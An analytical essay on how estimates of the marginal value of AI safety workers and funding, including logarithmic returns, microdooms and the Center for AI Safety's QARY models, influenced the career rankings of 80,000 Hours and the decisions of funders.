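80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for people who recruit and train others. If BlueDot's courses made each of its nearly 1,000 working alumni 10% more likely to join the field, its team of seven created the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 each. The 10% is an assumption, and at 1% each staff member would have created only 1.4 careers, not much more than they could have contributed by doing the work themselves. 80,000 Hours also recruits people for AI safety, so it has an interest in the higher figure. But it also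 reports that many promising ideas for expanding the field remain untried, which suggests that newcomers can still be founders even in a field of more than a thousand people.

Some work has to be done in order, and extra people cannot speed it up. If a research programme consists of ten experiments that each take a year and depend on the result of the one before, 1,000 people need ten years to finish it, just as ten people do. Adding people in any one year then brings steeply diminishing returns, while starting early is very valuable. If advanced AI arrives in eight years, a programme that starts a year late cannot make up the time by recruiting more people. A model that counts only total person-years leaves this out, because it treats ten people working for ten years as equal to 100 people working for one.

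A shortage of mentors has a similar effect on newcomers. Hilton called mentoring capacity a bottleneck in 2022, because the field had barely existed ten years earlier and had very few senior people. The number of trainees has since grown enormously, and 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two training organisations that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If half of the 600 technical researchers in the September 2025 survey acted as mentors, each would have six or seven fellows.

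Mentoring takes time away from research. If a newcomer takes up a tenth of the time of a senior researcher who produces five times as much, the newcomer's net contribution is only half of what they produce. The lost time is partly an investment, since today's fellows can become mentors in a few years. A field that grows too quickly for its senior staff may therefore have poor returns for a while and better ones later, a pattern that neither a logarithm nor a square root can represent.

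The shortage also makes the next person's value depend heavily on their skills. 80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but only a few from qualified people for a job helping to run the programme. An experienced manager might let several junior researchers work properly, while another junior researcher would compete with them for supervision. This evidence comes from organisations that were struggling to hire and may exaggerate the need, but it fits the small number of senior people in a field that had a few dozen workers in 2017.

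Headcounts also leave out some of the effort that goes into AI safety. University researchers and company engineers outside the field do some work that makes AI safer, and AI systems can do part of the research. If these sources add the equivalent of 2,000 people, growth in the field from 1,000 to 2,000 people raises total effort by only a third. Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next person then falls by a quarter, instead of the half calculated from headcount alone.

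## How far the estimates influenced career advice and funding

The clearest evidence that an estimate influenced a decision is a document in which somebody says that it did. 80,000 Hours has written that it traces its founding to data that the philosopher Toby Ord showed one of its founders, in which the best health treatments did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. Many of its staff then began giving at least a tenth of their incomes to global health charities. It would also be evidence of influence if advisers and funders changed their recommendations when a number changed, for example by ranking AI safety lower after the field had grown tenfold.

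The estimates' influence is easy to overstate, because advisers could recommend AI safety without relying on them. An adviser might recommend the field because few people work on it, without assuming any particular returns curve. Even an adviser who assumed logarithmic returns may not have used a published figure for what a career achieves, such as 49 microdooms.

### AI risk in the rankings of 80,000 Hours

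80,000 Hours wrote about the importance of AI in 2013, listed it among the most pressing problems in 2014 and has ranked it first since 2016. The top ranking predates the February 2017 framework, so the new definition of solvability cannot have produced it. Cotton-Barratt's posts had appeared by then and could have contributed, but in its account of 2016, 80,000 Hours emphasises how quickly AI was advancing. A computer had just mastered the board game Go much earlier than expected, and many researchers had begun to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes.

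Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours applied the revised scoring system to AI in a 2017 profile. He gave the problem 15 points for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, assuming that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1%. The total of 27 corresponds to roughly three microdooms for one more person. Wiblin also argued that newcomers could expect quick progress because the easiest discoveries were still available. This argument assumes diminishing returns but doesn't depend on a particular curve.

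The next profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), described solvability in words. In the comments, Hilton called the neglect of AI safety outside effective altruism "a key reason why it seems so useful to work on".

| Year | Risk of catastrophe | People | Annual funding | Solvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1–10% | Fewer than 100 | $10 million | A doubling cuts the risk by about 1% |
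| 2022 | About 10% | About 300 | $50 million (in 2020) | Moderate, but highly uncertain |
| 2026 | 10%, as an illustration | About 1,000 on alignment and control | Up to about $1 billion | Lower than for global health |

AI stayed at the top throughout, although the number of people working on the problem had grown about tenfold. Applying the logarithm would not necessarily have changed the ranking. Rescoring the problem with the 2026 headcount would take two points off neglectedness, but a risk of 10% would add a point to scale, so the total would fall only from 27 to 26. Using $1 billion of funding instead of the headcount would lower the total to 24, a 30-fold fall in value since 2017. Even that three-point drop is less than the four-point difference that 80,000 Hours wants to see before it trusts a ranking. The unchanged ranking therefore doesn't show whether the staff recalculated the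 scores or stopped using them.

The profiles also compare spending on safety with spending on making AI more powerful. Wiblin put the second at over 100 times the first in 2017, and by 2026, 80,000 Hours was citing hundreds of billions of dollars a year for it. These comparisons make safety work look neglected, but the logarithmic formula has no input for them. If safety researchers have to keep pace with developers, their field is falling behind when it grows tenfold while the industry grows a hundredfold. A user of the formula could account for this only by raising the estimate of risk or lowering solvability.

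### The logarithm in the 2026 ranking

In a note near the end of the 2026 ranking, 80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic calculation to argue that working on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as impactful as working on one of the best global health programmes. It first supposes that the two problems are equally large and that AI risk receives 1% as many resources. With logarithmic returns, extra work on AI risk is then 100 times as effective.

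80,000 Hours then adjusts this figure in both directions. A 10% chance of everyone dying is equivalent to about 800 million deaths, even without counting future generations, which makes AI risk look more important. But AI risk is also harder to reduce, and very large differences between problems tend to shrink on closer examination. 80,000 Hours ends up at 100 again, which it describes as an attempt to balance these considerations.

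The first step depends heavily on the logarithm. If progress grew with the square root of resources, a field with 1% of the resources would be only ten times as effective at the margin, rather than 100 times. It is unclear whether 80,000 Hours would then have concluded that AI work is ten times as impactful, because it made the later adjustments by judgement and didn't quantify them.

The same note contains a second calculation, which takes an average instead of using a curve. If 10,000 people together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each would save 8,000 lives on average, or one microdoom. 80,000 Hours puts this at perhaps 20 times what someone could save over a career by earning money to donate to global health, and considers that a low estimate. The next person to join may have a different effect from the average. If growth from 1,000 to 10,000 people lowered the risk by one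 percentage point along a logarithmic curve, the next person would avert 4.3 microdooms and the last would avert 0.4.

80,000 Hours advises readers to choose an outstanding opportunity on a problem in the second tier of its ranking over a mediocre one on a top problem, and to look for ways to use skills they already have.

### New priorities within AI

Growth in the field did change the advice about which AI risks to work on. In the 2026 ranking, 80,000 Hours says that AI risks have become less neglected and asks which stranger problems might now resemble AI safety in 2015. It suggests the moral status of digital minds, and the possibility that economic competition will gradually deprive people of power even if AI systems do what their users want. It says the right person could have even more impact by pioneering work on one of these than by working on its top three problems.

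One of those three is the use of AI to seize or concentrate power. 80,000 Hours added this problem to its list in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. It was unsure how likely or severe such power grabs could be, but thought working on them might be more important than working on AI takeover, especially given how neglected they were.

80,000 Hours ranked alignment and control nearly level with concentration of power by 2026, with about 1,000 people working on the first problem and only tens on the second. If 50 people worked on concentration of power and returns were logarithmic, a newcomer would do equal good in either field only if doubling the effort on alignment and control did 20 times as much good as doubling the effort on concentration of power. 80,000 Hours has not published such a comparison, so the ranking could equally reflect a judgement that both problems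 are serious.

Neglectedness was only one reason for the change. 80,000 Hours explains that more issues became apparent as AI advanced, so it might have added them even if the number of alignment researchers had stayed at 100.

People who enter AI safety seldom seem to credit a calculation for their choice. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, was a mathematics undergraduate when 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers and helped him find internships. He said the conversations helped him see safety research as a concrete and realistic career. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a particular fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of them may have come across an estimate through such a project, but the survey does not show whether the estimate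 persuaded them.

### Asking employers what a hire is worth

80,000 Hours also valued staff without using a returns curve. In surveys from around 2017 and 2018, it asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money a recent hire was worth to them. Leaders could answer from experience of how hard the post was to fill and what the new person had contributed. Because the answers were in money, they could help someone choose between taking a job and earning money to donate.

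The logarithmic approach can produce a figure of the same kind. Suppose a field's effective resources are the square root of its funding multiplied by its staff, as a commenter from 80,000 Hours proposed for the framework. Then

value of one more worker, in dollars = total funding / number of workers

Wiblin's figures for 2017, $10 million and about 100 people, imply that a worker is worth $100,000 a year. A leader who would rather lose $1 million in donations than a worker for a year must think that staff matter ten times as much, relative to money, as the formula assumes. Wiblin thought funding was then in surplus and researchers were scarce, so a high answer would not have been absurd.

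But the leaders were valuing people they had already selected, who were probably better than the next applicant. They could also give a high figure without having to pay it. And they assumed that their organisation's work was important, so their answers can help someone decide whether to work on AI safety or donate to it, but not whether AI safety does more good than malaria prevention.

80,000 Hours used similar evidence from employers in its later guide to fieldbuilding. Leaders across the field told it that many people in research and policy jobs should be recruiting and training others instead. Training organisations expected about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only around 300 fellows in other kinds of work. Even in a fellowship for university group organisers, most participants went on to research. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends fieldbuilding even to people who would make good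 researchers. It bases this advice on the neglectedness of fieldbuilding, which it infers from unfilled jobs.

It also reports that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the second best. This gap raises a strong applicant's counterfactual value regardless of the field's size, but the logarithmic formula doesn't account for the gap.

### How funders used the assumption

A funder can act on Open Philanthropy's default assumption of logarithmic returns without estimating what an AI safety worker achieves. If returns are logarithmic in every area, total spending in each area should be proportional to the good that doubling it would do. For example, if doubling spending on AI safety does three times as much good as doubling spending on pandemic prevention, AI safety should receive three times as much money. If returns were constant, the funder would give everything to the area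 with the higher return. Assuming logarithmic returns therefore favors spreading money across several causes, but no known AI safety grant can be traced to Open Philanthropy's default.

In 2022, members of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether returns to longtermist spending, which is meant to benefit future generations, were logarithmic. One pointed to an argument Benjamin Todd had made the previous November. Todd thought the standard for longtermist grants had fallen only a little, even though funding had risen dramatically. Donors had begun to fund things like PhD programmes, which he considered somewhat less effective than supporting the main organisations.

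Todd explained that longtermists care more about the total ever spent on a problem than about this year's budget. Extra money lowers expected returns only if it exceeds what people already expected. Suppose donors expect a field to receive $10 billion over its lifetime, and its annual budget then doubles from $100 million to $200 million exactly as planned. The expected total has not changed, so marginal value stays the same. If donors learn of an unexpected $1 billion, the total becomes $11 billion and marginal value falls by about 9%. Someone who applied the logarithm to annual spending would have concluded that the planned doubling halved marginal value.

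Another explanation raised in the discussion was that returns diminish quickly within a year, while the field's capacity to use money well grows each year. Todd also expected research to uncover new opportunities. A roughly constant standard for grants fits all of these explanations, so it is poor evidence for any one curve. Todd did expect returns to fall steeply eventually. He thought projects able to absorb billions, such as a $3.5 billion programme to develop vaccines, were likely to be 10 to 100 times less effective than the best opportunities then available.

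According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, also recommended a grant of $119,670 to Cotton-Barratt to estimate the value of extra resources in AI safety. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded the institute's grants programme. The project was meant to work out what the AI safety community should fund. For the project, Max Dalton built a model of how money and people turn into progress.

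The model suited technical research better than strategy work, whose effects are hard to quantify, yet strategy seemed to be one of the areas most short of people. Seb Farquhar, a colleague, found that strategy, outreach and policy had not kept up with the growth in AI safety spending, so he recommended more of them. Kumar describes this advice as based on funding patterns, so here too a simple count of resources led to a practical recommendation. The funders' use of the model is undocumented.

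### The Center for AI Safety's models

The best documented use of a numerical model is by the Center for AI Safety, a research and fieldbuilding organisation. It commissioned cost-effectiveness models to help it choose between programmes, and wrote in 2023 that the models had so far "assisted our evaluations" of programmes for students and professionals.

The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). A scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic ten times as relevant, would produce 100 QARYs in a year, or 84 after small discounts for time and productivity. The Center subtracts the QARYs it would expect without the programme from those it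 expects with it, then divides the difference by the programme's cost.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, an undergraduate course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Research competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
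| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The models give a QARY the same value however many other people are doing research, so a programme that produces 1,000 researchers gets the same credit for each as one that produces ten. If returns were logarithmic instead, doubling a field of 600 people would make the average newcomer worth only about 69% as much as the first. The last column of the table is also hard to interpret for the social event, because $1 million would pay for about 190 such events and the later ones would reach many of the same people.

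The Center accounts for crowding only by discounting later research. It values research done a year from now 20% less than research done today, and considers a 30% discount plausible. It argues that new research topics often grow exponentially, so they are much more neglected at the start, and that early researchers can influence everyone who follows. The Center thinks interpretability research, which examines how AI systems work internally, might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier.

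A 20% annual discount matches logarithmic returns in a field whose cumulative effort grows by 25% a year, because each year's work is then worth 1/1.25, or 80%, of the previous year's. Growth of 25% is within the range reported for AI safety staff. But the Center's discount depends only on the date. If the field stopped growing, marginal value would fall more slowly under a logarithmic model, while the Center's discount would stay at 20% a year unless someone changed it.

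This assumption has a large effect on the choice between students and professionals. A student entering the third year of university might finish a PhD in eight years. At a 20% annual discount, six years of research then are worth one year today. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, because researchers will have better AI systems to study, only 0.23 years then are worth one year today. The two exchange rates differ 26-fold, and the second favours student programmes much more.

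The Center presented the models as a starting point for discussion and warned that they ignore interactions between programmes. Many of the inputs were quick guesses. By the time it published its evaluation, the Center had already replaced MLSS with a course that it expected to be more cost-effective. The low score for MLSS is consistent with that decision, but it does not show whether the model led to the decision or came afterwards. A forum member later asked whether the results had changed the Center's choice of programmes, which cannot be determined from the published models.

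### Why explicit estimates carry little weight

Karnofsky's 2011 argument against taking estimates literally gave funders a reason to distrust such figures. It implies that the less reliable an estimate is, the further a donor should move it towards a prior, as Dickens did in his spreadsheet. If P is the uncertainty of the prior and E is the uncertainty of the estimate, both in orders of magnitude, then

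weight on the estimate = P² / (P² + E²)

Suppose a typical option has a value of 1, and the prior is uncertain by half an order of magnitude:

| | Estimated value | Uncertainty of the estimate | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health charity | 10 | 0.25 orders of magnitude | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| AI safety project | 1,000 | 2 orders of magnitude | 0.06 | 1.5 |

The AI safety project looks 100 times as good as the health charity before the adjustment and a quarter as good after it. A wider prior can reverse this result, as in Dickens's spreadsheet. If the prior were uncertain by two orders of magnitude, the AI safety project would have an adjusted value of about 32 and the health charity just under 10.

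Karnofsky later helped direct large sums to AI safety at Open Philanthropy. In 2012 he had argued that people could design AI systems as passive tools, which would make them easier to control. By 2017, Wiblin wrote, Karnofsky had changed his view significantly and represented one of the field's major funders. Wiblin describes him changing his mind about the danger, not about the returns to research, so it is less likely that a calculation of marginal value persuaded him. Still, Karnofsky had never objected to using estimates as one consideration among several.

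Explicit estimates remained rare even after AI safety had become a major cause. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Abramovitch complained that effective altruists seldom publish cost-effectiveness calculations for AI safety, though he allowed that funders might make them privately. He was a regrantor, recommending grants with other people's money, at Manifund, a funding platform that wanted better estimates of its grants' impact.

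Abramovitch's post, subtitled *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, compares video channels by how many minutes people watch per dollar, adjusted for the audience and the message. Good channels achieved about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. These figures are averages, and he acknowledged that a funder would probably want the marginal value. He also did not think the results should cause large shifts in funding.

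The responses showed how much such figures can depend on disputed inputs. One video maker said that Abramovitch had counted only a tenth of his viewing time and overstated his costs threefold, and that his score should be 389 instead of 18. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but defended the costs, because he had counted unpaid work at the rate the video maker charged.

Rational Animations, a channel that had received about $2.8 million from Open Philanthropy, came eighth on this measure, mainly because its videos were expensive. Open Philanthropy made those grants before Abramovitch published his figures, so it is unclear from them whether it would have followed such a ranking. The channel had attracted far more money than its rivals without a public comparison of this kind.

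Some of the published estimates also seem to have reached few readers. Hazem looked for earlier calculations of what one more safety researcher achieves and found only Taylor's 2022 estimate, although the 2015 calculator and the 2023 microdooms post addressed almost the same question. The answer did convince Hazem, who was using it to choose a career.

At least one reader also wrote that Hazem's post had made direct work look more valuable. The reader had previously assumed that donating a safety researcher's salary to the field would do as much good as becoming a researcher.
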